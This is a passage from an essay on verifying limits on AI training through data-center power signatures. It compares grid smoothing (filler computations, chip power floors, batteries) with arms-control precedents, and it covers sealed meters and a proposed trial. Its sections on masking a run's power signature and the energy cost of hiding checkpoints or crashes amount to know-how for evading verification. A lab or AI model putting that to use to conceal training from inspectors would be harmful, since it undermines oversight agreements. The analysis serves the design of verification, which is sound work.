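Even nuclear plants could change what they produced and still give off the same heat. Portsmouth stopped making weapons-grade uranium in 1993 but kept enriching uranium for power stations, so its roofs stayed warm. Zhang and von Hippel therefore thought satellites could help confirm a complete shutdown, but that inspectors would have to visit any enrichment plant that kept running.

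Data centers can also change their work much faster than nuclear production plants. A diffusion plant needs two or three months of operation before it produces weapons-grade uranium steadily, and reactor fuel has to stay in place for at least several weeks. A satellite that passed every few days would be very unlikely to miss either. A data-center operator can switch from inference to training in minutes, so infrequent images provide much less assurance. Reeves could take eight months over his analysis because Verkh Neyvinsk would operate for decades, but a 90-day training run would end long before an analysis that slow was finished.

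The closest parallel to the centrifuge would be a way to train models with a tenth of the energy. A run that now occupies a 150 MW site would need only 15 MW, and hundreds of data centers are already that large. More efficient chips could achieve this after a little over three doublings in performance per watt, but a state would have to make or buy them, and others might notice. A better training method would leave less evidence, because a lab could use it on the chips it already has. A lab could also adopt it faster than the Soviet Union adopted the centrifuge, which took seven years to go from a pilot plant to full industrial operation.

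## Smoothing and masking the power signature

The power signature of a training run may disappear without anyone trying to hide it. Rapid swings in demand can damage equipment on the grid, so data-center operators already use software, chip settings and batteries to even them out. This smoothing can remove most of a fluctuation that repeats every second, at modest cost. It has much less effect on changes that last for hours, and it can't conceal the energy a run uses over several weeks.

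### Why the grid needs a steady load

Generators can't change their output as fast as a training run changes its power draw. *EasyRider* describes a job on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. Its draw changes by that 28 MW within milliseconds. A fast gas turbine, which can change its output by 10–20 MW a minute, would need 1.4 to 2.8 minutes to make the same change. According to NVIDIA, other power sources can take up to 90 minutes to respond.

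Regular swings are especially dangerous if they match a frequency at which part of the grid naturally oscillates. Choukse and colleagues list such frequencies below 1 Hz in long transmission lines, at 1–2.5 Hz between neighboring power plants, and from about 7 Hz up in turbine shafts. Most published training cadences fall in the two lower ranges. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation that stopped only when its operators shut the unit down. The source of the oscillation was about 200 MW, and the synchronized part of a large training load could be much bigger. Choukse and colleagues say there were no serious disruptions, but *EasyRider*, apparently describing the same event, reports damaged generators hundreds of miles away.

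Utilities may therefore set several kinds of limit:

- how many megawatts a site's load may rise or fall each second
- how far the load may swing in the short term, for example by 10 MW during a 100 MW job
- how strong the swings may be at sensitive frequencies, for example between 0.1 and 20 Hz

None of these limits requires a perfectly flat load. A job that met the 10 MW limit could still swing by 10 MW in every iteration, and a suitable meter could easily record that swing. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, removing half the swing at frequencies near the cadence lowered the tracker's detection rate by at most two percentage points.

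### What grid operators required in 2026

American grid authorities have so far asked large sites mainly for information. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the organization issued its May alert partly because of oscillations that develop within seconds and leave little or no time to respond. Yet none of the alert's seven recommended actions sets a limit on those oscillations.

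NERC also published a guideline in May, *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), which asks large sites to tell planners how much their load varies within a minute. Henry's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes the guideline's advice as voluntary. But the guideline says that if a site needs energy storage or other equipment to keep the grid stable, the grid company may have to delay its connection or restrict its operation until the equipment is ready. For a lab in a hurry, a delay could be a stronger incentive than a fine. *EasyRider* reports that some data-center projects have already been refused because of the instability that training can cause.

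Texas has adopted a binding rule on a related problem, keeping large computing sites connected during brief disturbances in voltage or frequency. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026) describes the requirements, which the state's utility commission approved on July 9, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). Utility Dive reports that a site that fails to meet them faces no immediate penalty, but has 90 days from ERCOT's request to explain the failure and another 90 to plan a correction.

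The Texas rule should make utility data easier to interpret, because fewer sites would switch to backup power during a grid disturbance and look as if they had paused training. It does not require anyone to smooth a training run's power draw.

Limits on how large sites vary their load may become stricter. ESIG, a group of grid engineers, recommends requirements for these sites that cover both the speed of load changes and repeated cycling.

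### Filler computations, power floors and batteries

During training, the chips' power draw dips while they wait for the network. A second program can fill these dips by giving the chips calculations whose results nobody uses. Choukse and colleagues built such a system, called Firefly, which checks each GPU's activity every millisecond. Firefly slowed training by less than 5%, but it occupied many of the servers' main processors, and a fault in the filler program could spread to the training job.

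Meta uses a simpler method at the 150 MW site described earlier: its filler runs continuously. When the filler's own calculations slow down, which indicates that training needs the chip, it backs off. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues considered starting the filler only during dips, but this would have required large changes to the training software, and the site's power sensors were too slow to trigger the filler.

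Ardestani and colleagues say that the filler "completely mitigated" the training pulses in a cluster that filled a whole region of their network. That may be too strong. The site's rack power supplies report averages over one second, so a graph of their readings could not show a one-second cycle. Also, a chip that normally runs at the site's limit of 1,020 watts could still dip by 220 watts if the filler held it at 800. If all 83,000 chips dipped together, the swing would be about 18 MW. Meta could find out how much of the pulsing remains by measuring the site's supply 20 times a second with the filler on and off.

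NVIDIA's GB200 has power smoothing built into the chip. Microsoft says in its blog post *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (2025) that it helped develop this feature. Operators can set how quickly power rises and falls, a minimum power level, and how long the chip stays at that level after work stops. Cloud providers can change these settings without their customers' help.

The chip's minimum power draw can be set to at most 90% of its rated power. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues using a recorded training load, this setting increased energy use by 10.5%. The chip can still briefly exceed its rating by 10%, so its power draw can vary by up to 20% of the rating. For a 100 MW job, that could mean a 20 MW swing, twice what the utility in the earlier example would allow.

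NVIDIA's newer GB300 system adds capacitors, but *EasyRider* notes that they smooth only power changes lasting up to 60 milliseconds. They can soften the edges of a training cycle but not remove it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated smoothing over as long as a second, and the tracker still found every run.

Batteries and capacitors can also store energy during the dips and release it during the peaks. This lowers the site's peak demand without slowing training. Choukse and colleagues prefer to put the storage in each rack, where it also protects the equipment between the rack and the grid. They would use the chips' own controls for large starts and stops, because storing enough energy for those rare events would take too much space and money.

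A data center's existing backup batteries are poorly suited to smoothing a training load. According to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), they can supply power for only minutes and are not designed for constant use. Batteries serving the whole site have more capacity, but controlling them well enough to smooth the load is still an open problem.

| Method | Effect on training speed | Energy cost | Equipment |
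|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly | Less than 5% slower | Filler consumes extra energy | Main processors to monitor the GPUs |
| Meta's filler | Less than 3% slower | Filler consumes extra energy | None beyond the GPUs |
| GB200 power floor | Very small | 10.5% more in one simulation | Built in, but wears out with use |
| Rack batteries | None | Losses in charging and discharging | Batteries and power electronics |

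*Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes that sites running several jobs delay the start of some by a few seconds, so that the jobs' power swings partly cancel. This needs no batteries and doesn't interrupt running jobs, but it can't help when a single synchronized run fills the site.

### How much of each cycle survives

*EasyRider* gives enough detail to calculate the effect of a battery at different timescales. It is a prototype rack power supply, tested at 10 kW, whose battery makes the grid's supply follow the rack's demand gradually. For a regular cycle of frequency *f*, the share of the swing that still reaches the grid is:

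share remaining = 1 ÷ √(1 + (2π*fT*)²)

*T* is the time the supply takes to complete about two-thirds of its response to a sudden change. A *T* of 10 seconds would spread most of a sudden drop over half a minute, similar to what *EasyRider* reports.

At 1 Hz, only 1.6% of the swing would remain. At 0.2 Hz, the most common frequency in Dominion's record, 8% would remain. In Choukse and colleagues' recorded training load, the largest dips come about every 22 seconds, and a third of a swing that slow would remain. Runs with long iterations may therefore keep more of their power signature than smaller, faster runs.

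Even the 1.6% might be detectable, because the battery also weakens the load's other fluctuations at nearby frequencies, and the training cycle would still stand out from them. But a 30 MW swing would shrink to less than 1 MW, which the meter's noise could hide. The meter's precision, which hardly mattered in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, would become important.

This battery would barely disguise a longer event. If a checkpoint cut the load by 75 MW for 20 seconds, the supply would still fall by about 65 MW, though it would fall and recover more gradually. The battery would hardly change 15-minute averages, so one could still date the run from a utility's billing records about as well as before.

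### The energy needed to hide each event

Suppose that a run draws 100 MW for half a second and 70 MW for the next half-second. The energy missing from each dip is small:

30,000 kW × 0.5 seconds ÷ 3,600 = 4.2 kWh

If a data center's power draw alternated between 100 MW and 70 MW during training, with equal time at each level, filler computations that held it at 100 MW would use an extra 360 MWh a day. A battery could instead charge at 15 MW during each dip and discharge at 15 MW during each peak, so that the grid supplied a constant 85 MW. If the battery lost 10% of the energy it handled, it would waste 18 MWh a day.

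The battery would still wear noticeably. In 90 days it would charge and discharge 7.8 million times, moving as much energy as about 1,080 full charges of a 15 MWh battery. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the operator would need power electronics large enough to handle the whole power swing.

Hiding longer events takes far more energy. The next table again assumes that the chips still draw 25 MW after a 100 MW run stops.

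| What the operator wants to hide | Energy needed |
|---|---|
| One 30 MW dip lasting half a second | 4.2 kWh |
| A 20-second checkpoint | 420 kWh |
| An 18-minute crash | 22.5 MWh |
| A week of idle chips after a run | 12,600 MWh |
| One day of the whole run | 2,400 MWh |

The 15 MWh battery could power the whole run for only nine minutes. Even a battery that lasted a day would merely postpone the demand, because the operator would have to recharge it.

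A large battery could hide an 18-minute crash from the utility's meter by absorbing the power that the chips stopped using, but the chips would still give off less heat. The water in the earlier cooling example would become about 9 °C cooler, and an observer who could compare electricity with heat would notice the mismatch. Filler computations would keep both steady, but they would use as much power as the work they replaced.

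### What smoothing keeps from a spy

Smoothing mainly hides what kind of work a site is doing. An observer who can't see the regular power swings of training has to rely on weaker evidence, such as how often the load drops. The size of those swings can also help separate a training run's power use from that of other work at the same site, so smoothing leaves the observer with only the site's total power for estimating the size of the run.

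Even if a data center smooths the one-second cycle in its power draw, a rival can still date the end of a training run closely enough to time a theft of the model's weights. Smoothing also doesn't hide the site's location, its capacity or the files that record its jobs.

Smoothing can also create new files worth stealing. Choukse and colleagues recommend a safety system that continuously checks the site's power for dangerous frequencies in case the smoothing fails. A spy who gained access to that system might find measurements of the training run's cadence.

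Smoothing therefore seems worth buying for the grid's sake, with some secrecy as a side benefit. If a site's power supply shows no cadence, the operator may be running inference, protecting the grid or hiding a training run, and an observer can't tell which from the power reading alone.

### Keeping the whole site busy

Running the site at full capacity all the time would hide the dates of a training run better than any smoothing device. A lab could serve customers or process large batches of documents whenever it wasn't training, so power and heat wouldn't drop for long when a run ended. If the other work were useful, the secrecy would cost almost nothing.

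Running filler computation on the idle chips would cost more, but a rich lab could afford it. In the example, keeping those chips at full power would take an extra 75 MW, or 1,800 MWh a day. At an assumed electricity price of $60 per MWh, that would cost $108,000 a day, at a site whose chips cost roughly $1.8 billion at $30,000 each.

Keeping a data center fully used masks training only if the load is very steady. Epoch AI estimates that sites typically average 60–80% of their capacity, which suggests that few achieve this now. Power draw may also change with the type of work. In tests by Vercellino and colleagues, a busy inference server drew only about 80% of its processors' rated power, so a switch from training to inference could show up as a lasting drop of up to a fifth. When a training run crashed, the lab would have to give thousands of chips other work within seconds. If a run stopped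 as often as Llama 3's and each stop lasted 18 minutes, filling the gaps would take about 190 MWh a day, or 8% of the run's energy.

A lab that successfully masked its power signature would hide when it trained, but an outsider could still calculate the largest training run that the site's energy use allowed. A rival that couldn't rule out such a run might plan for it, even if the lab had used its chips only to answer customers' questions during that period.

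## Hiding the signature from spies while showing it to inspectors

A battery that hides a training run's power fluctuations from a foreign spy also hides them from a treaty partner who measures the same power line. If the lab doesn't smooth its load, both can see them. Whether the lab must choose between secrecy and verification depends on where the verifier may put a meter and how the lab smooths its load. The next table shows what a fast meter could reveal, assuming the load drops when the run ends.

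| Position of the meter | No smoothing | Smoothing by batteries | Smoothing by filler computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the fence | Rhythm and dates | Dates | Dates |
| Inside, between the batteries and the chips | Rhythm and dates | Rhythm and dates | Dates, perhaps a faint rhythm |

Hiding the signature from spies also hides it from a verifier who has to watch from a distance. This conflict mostly disappears if the verifier can put a meter on the chips' side of the batteries, because the meter records the rhythm even though the power drawn from the line outside stays flat. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter on the battery itself would also work, since a battery that cancels the swings has to charge and discharge in time with them.

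The number of meters needed depends on where the batteries are. If each of the 60 main switchboards at Meta's 150 MW site had its own battery, 60 meters would be enough. Choukse and colleagues prefer to put storage in the racks, and that site has about 2,300 racks.

Filler computations are harder to handle because they even out the chips' own power draw, so moving the meter closer to the chips still wouldn't show the rhythm. An agreement could therefore allow any amount of smoothing as long as it happens between the verifier's meter and the grid. Operators would have to switch off filler programs and the chips' minimum-power settings, and buy batteries instead.

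The verifier may work for the state whose spies the lab fears, so even after granting access, the two sides still have to agree on how much of the reading the verifier may see. American and Soviet negotiators spent decades on a similar question about missiles.

### The ban on deliberate concealment

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defenses against nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance by national technical means, and each promised not to interfere with the other's or to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". But the treaty did not require changes to current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a factory that already assembled radars indoors could continue to do so.

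An AI agreement with the same wording would probably permit the smoothing that operators already use to protect the grid. Smoothing that a lab installed after signing would be more contentious, because the lab could install far more than the grid needed. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to swing by 10 MW and the lab reduced the swing to half a megawatt, the verifier would have reason to ask why. The lab might still have an innocent reason, since batteries also protect its own equipment.

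The ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission where the two sides could discuss ambiguous situations, including unintended interference with monitoring, and volunteer information. A similar body for AI could let an operator explain new power equipment before the other side took it for concealment.

### The dispute over encrypted missile tests

During a test flight, a missile transmits telemetry, which includes measurements of its acceleration, its temperatures and the times at which its stages separate. According to the State Department fact sheet *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), receivers on land or at sea collect these signals so that analysts can assess the missile's performance. A rival can collect them too. Telemetry resembles a data center's power signature because engineers need both for their own work, and both can reveal to a rival whether a state is complying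 with an agreement, along with much that the state would like to keep secret.

In the late 1970s the United States wanted the most important Soviet telemetry to stay readable to check compliance with a new treaty, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. The Soviet Union had reason to resist because the data could also reveal a missile's size and accuracy. The compromise in *SALT II* (1979) let each side transmit telemetry however it liked, including in code, unless this impeded verification. The treaty did not list which measurements had to stay readable. Moscow had reportedly turned down an American proposal for a written understanding on what it could scramble.

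The weakness of this wording was apparent before anyone signed it. In December 1978, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance reported in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had accepted the modified language and had not disputed that a practice dating from July 29 would impede verification. That same month, while Vance was in talks on the treaty, the Soviet Union encrypted data from a test of its heaviest missile, according to the press report *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*. Another report, *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, described an American warning that such concealment would violate the new agreement.

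To win such an argument, the United States would have had to explain which measurements it needed, and doing so could have revealed what its receivers could pick up. Soviet officials reportedly tried to draw out such details in the 1980s. They also said that SALT II did not strictly bind either side, because neither had ratified it.

President Reagan withdrew from the agreement in 1986, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists encrypted telemetry among the violations he cited. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* claims the Soviets encrypted more than 90% of the test data from one new missile. The foundation was a strong critic of Moscow, and the Soviets denied concealing the data.

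A rule against smoothing that "impedes verification" could start the same argument about AI. Specifying the measurement in the agreement would be safer. The agreement could, for example, require a meter between the batteries and the chips that takes 20 readings a second and averages them over less than half a second. This would work only if operators could not use the published method to evade detection. Kimpson and colleagues' results are encouraging because they assumed in their tests that the operator knew the detector, its settings and its alarm threshold.

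### Exchanging recordings under START

START, the 1991 treaty that cut both sides' long-range nuclear forces, replaced SALT II's vague standard with a duty to share nearly all flight-test data. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, both sides had to take measurements during every flight test and broadcast them unencrypted, with limited exceptions. They then exchanged copies of the tapes, due within 50 days of the test, and the data needed to interpret them.

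Each side also needed machines that could play the other's tapes. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol* required the United States and Russia to supply each other with this equipment and listed the make and model. The recipient therefore used the sender's hardware, but could compare the tape with what its own receivers had recorded. *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Telemetry Protocol* barred the recipient from publishing the data, which gave some protection against third countries as long as the recipient kept its copies safe.

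When the United States and Russia negotiated New START in 2010, Russia wanted to stop sharing telemetry. American officials accepted that they did not need it to verify the new limits. *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (2021), by the Russian think tank PIR Center, says the US Senate still valued the exchange as a way to build confidence. It adds that the exchanges were too few to help the United States improve its missile defenses, which suggests Russia feared they would.

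The resulting exchange was much narrower:

- It covered at most five launches a year, with equal numbers from each side, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.
- It left out telemetry from reentry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads, according to the treaty annex published by the Defense Department.
- It could come long after the launch. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012), from February of that year, dealt with launches in 2011.

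The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, objected that Russia could encrypt its other tests and would probably share data only from aging missiles. The exchange also depended on good relations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia stopped sharing telemetry in 2023 and the United States followed. The treaty has since expired.

A lab that chose which days of power data to share could leave out any that were incriminating. An agreement could instead require a sealed recording of each day's power data and let the verifier draw ten days at random at the end of the year. A hidden 90-day run would include at least one of those days about 94% of the time. The lab would reveal its load on only ten days, all in the past.

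### Delayed data and coarse data

Delay and averaging both reduce what a verifier receives, but they protect different information. Hourly averages remove the rhythm that the verifier needs to recognize training. They still reveal the start and end dates, which a thief or saboteur wants and which are more dangerous to release than the rhythm.

If a lab waits until six months after a training run ends to share the run's detailed power record, the record can still show that the site was training, but it no longer helps anyone sabotage the run. The old dates could still help a rival predict the lab's next release.

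Delaying the data means a verifier may discover a violation only after the forbidden model exists. With START's 50-day deadline, data from the first day of a 90-day run would arrive 40 days before the run ended. The verifier would have time to object, but a hostile inspecting state would also have time to plan an attack. A delay longer than the run would leave neither of them time to act before it ended.

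Delayed data still have to come from a recorder the verifier trusts. After a false alarm, the operator would need to explain a job that finished months earlier. It would therefore have to keep detailed job logs for at least that long, and those logs would also be worth stealing.

### A sealed meter

A sealed meter would analyze its own readings and report only the result. At 20 readings a second, one result a day would replace 1.7 million readings.

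How much the meter's output reveals depends on the agreement. If the agreement bans training at the site, the meter at a compliant site gives no alarms except false ones, and the inspecting state learns little beyond whether the site appears to comply. If the agreement permits some training, a daily alarm would show when each permitted run began and ended. The meter should then report on a longer period instead, such as whether the site stayed below its energy limit for the quarter.

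The yes-or-no answer matters because an energy total can reveal when a training run started. Suppose a site draws 50 MW, starts a run during a 90-day quarter, and draws 150 MW from then on. A reported total of 216,000 MWh means the average was 100 MW, so the run must have started on about day 45. Even if other work had shifted the average by 3 MW, the estimate would be off by less than three days. A rival would need to know both power levels, but could estimate them fairly well from the totals for the quarters before and after. A report that the site had stayed below 250,000 MWh would reveal much less.

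Both the lab and the verifier have to trust the meter. Baker and colleagues propose random dismantling, which would help reassure the lab. If the verifier supplies ten meters, the lab can install one at random and take the other nine apart. If one meter had a hidden transmitter, the lab would install it only one time in ten and would otherwise have a good chance of finding it. The installed meter stays in the lab's building, so the verifier needs a reliable seal against tampering. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures among the problems engineers still have to solve.

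The verifier can also detect training sooner by accepting more false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues' running total shrinks by about 18% (a geometric average) with each honest five-minute recording, while a clear recording of training multiplies it by about 35. A long honest period therefore lowers the total so much that a later training run takes longer to trigger the alarm. Restarting the total removes this delay but adds another chance of a false alarm. The next table applies their 0.1% false-alarm rate to each period between restarts.

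| Running total restarts | False alarms a year at 100 honest sites | Longest wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Up to 37 | 1.5 hours |
| Every month | About 1 | 1.6 days |
| Every year | 0.1 | 20 days |

Monthly restarts look like the best of these options for catching a 90-day run. The detection times depend on every recording of the run being clear, so a disguised run would take longer to detect. The false-alarm figures depend on honest recordings being independent of each other, which they may not be at a real site.

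### Information barriers and recorded templates

Warhead inspectors want to know whether an object is a real nuclear warhead, but a detailed measurement of its radiation could reveal its design. Engineers have therefore developed systems in which a computer examines the measurement and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The sealed electronics between the detector and the light are called an information barrier. The computer may test for general properties, such as the presence of plutonium, or compare the measurement with a template recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

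Kimpson compares his reference check to the template method, with recordings of permitted work as the template. In both cases the hard part is showing that the template is authentic. Inspectors would have to be present when the recordings are made to make sure the work included no hidden training.

Even if the readings stayed behind a barrier, inspectors would learn from their visits roughly what kinds of work the site does, and they could infer from each request for a new recording that the lab was about to introduce a new model. The lab could hide the timing of new models by making new recordings every month, whether it needed them or not.

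The lab also needs to know that the barrier doesn't leak, and the inspectors need to know that the green light depends on the measurement. Inspectors could check the light by having the lab run a known training job, though this would not expose every fault.

A barrier that hides secrets also hides the cause of a false alarm. Kimpson suggests treating an alarm like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declared work.

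Inspectors could begin investigating without opening the sealed recordings. The operator would rerun the job it thought had caused the alarm while inspectors watched the light. If the light turned red again, the job would be a plausible explanation. A dishonest operator could later write a harmless program that also set off the alarm, so the explanation should count only if the operator had already logged the job when the alarm sounded. If the light stayed green, inspectors could ask for the recordings from the hour of the alarm, and ask for the code only after that.

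### Objections from labs and states

Labs have good reason to worry that inspectors may be spies. The people who install and repair the meters have to enter the building, regardless of what data the meters report. They may see which chips the lab uses, and a rival who learned this could estimate the lab's computing much more precisely. A lab could cover its racks and have its own staff attach the meters while inspectors watched, but the inspectors would then see less of what they were supposed to check.

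This problem is likely to be worst in the early years of an agreement. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready, so states that wanted an agreement soon would have to let inspectors see more. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit verification to operations that use thousands of AI chips for months, and require several parties to approve any enforcement by the monitoring devices.

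The verifier's meter would also create a new target for data theft. Building-management systems rarely need more than one reading a minute, whereas this meter would take 1,200. At two bytes per reading, a thief could quickly copy a year of data, which would take up only about 1.3 gigabytes. The meter could overwrite its readings after a week, long enough to investigate most alarms, and encrypt them so that opening them required both sides' keys. But the random audits described above would need recordings from the whole year. States would have to decide whether the extra assurance from these audits justified keeping a record that third countries would also want.

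States can't reasonably ban smoothing that keeps the grid stable, and a government would be right to reject an agreement that put its generators at risk. Requiring smoothing on the grid's side of the meter would address most of this objection, but it wouldn't be cheap. A site that relies on filler computations would have to install batteries before it could turn the filler off. Some sites, such as military ones, may never allow a foreign meter, so the conflict between smoothing and verification would remain there.

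### What a trial would have to show

Kimpson and colleagues say that claims about what reaches an outside sensor remain predictions until somebody takes readings from the chips and an external meter at the same time. A company could do this at one of its own sites. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programs, either based on voluntary commitments or run with government AI security institutes, and exercises in which experts try to defeat the system.

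The trial should record a large training run from start to finish on both sides of the site's batteries. To support the case for a meter inside the fence, it would have to produce these results:

- The detector finds the run from the inner meter's readings but not from the outer meter's.
- The inner meter raises no false alarms in about 3,000 site-days of varied permitted work, such as 300 days at ten buildings. That would give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1% a day.
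- The lab's own engineers, who know how the detector works, can't hide a run without making it several times more expensive.
- Analysts playing the part of a hostile inspecting state get the alarm log, the outer meter's readings and notes from the inspectors' visits. They can't date the run or estimate its size much better than analysts who have only the outer readings and public information.
- Specialists can neither falsify the meter's reports nor extract its stored readings without breaking a seal.

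The trial's organizers should also trigger a false alarm without telling the lab's staff or the inspectors. The lab would then have to clear itself using only the agreed steps. If it could do so only by revealing its full job schedule, every false alarm would give the inspecting state the information the sealed meter was supposed to protect.
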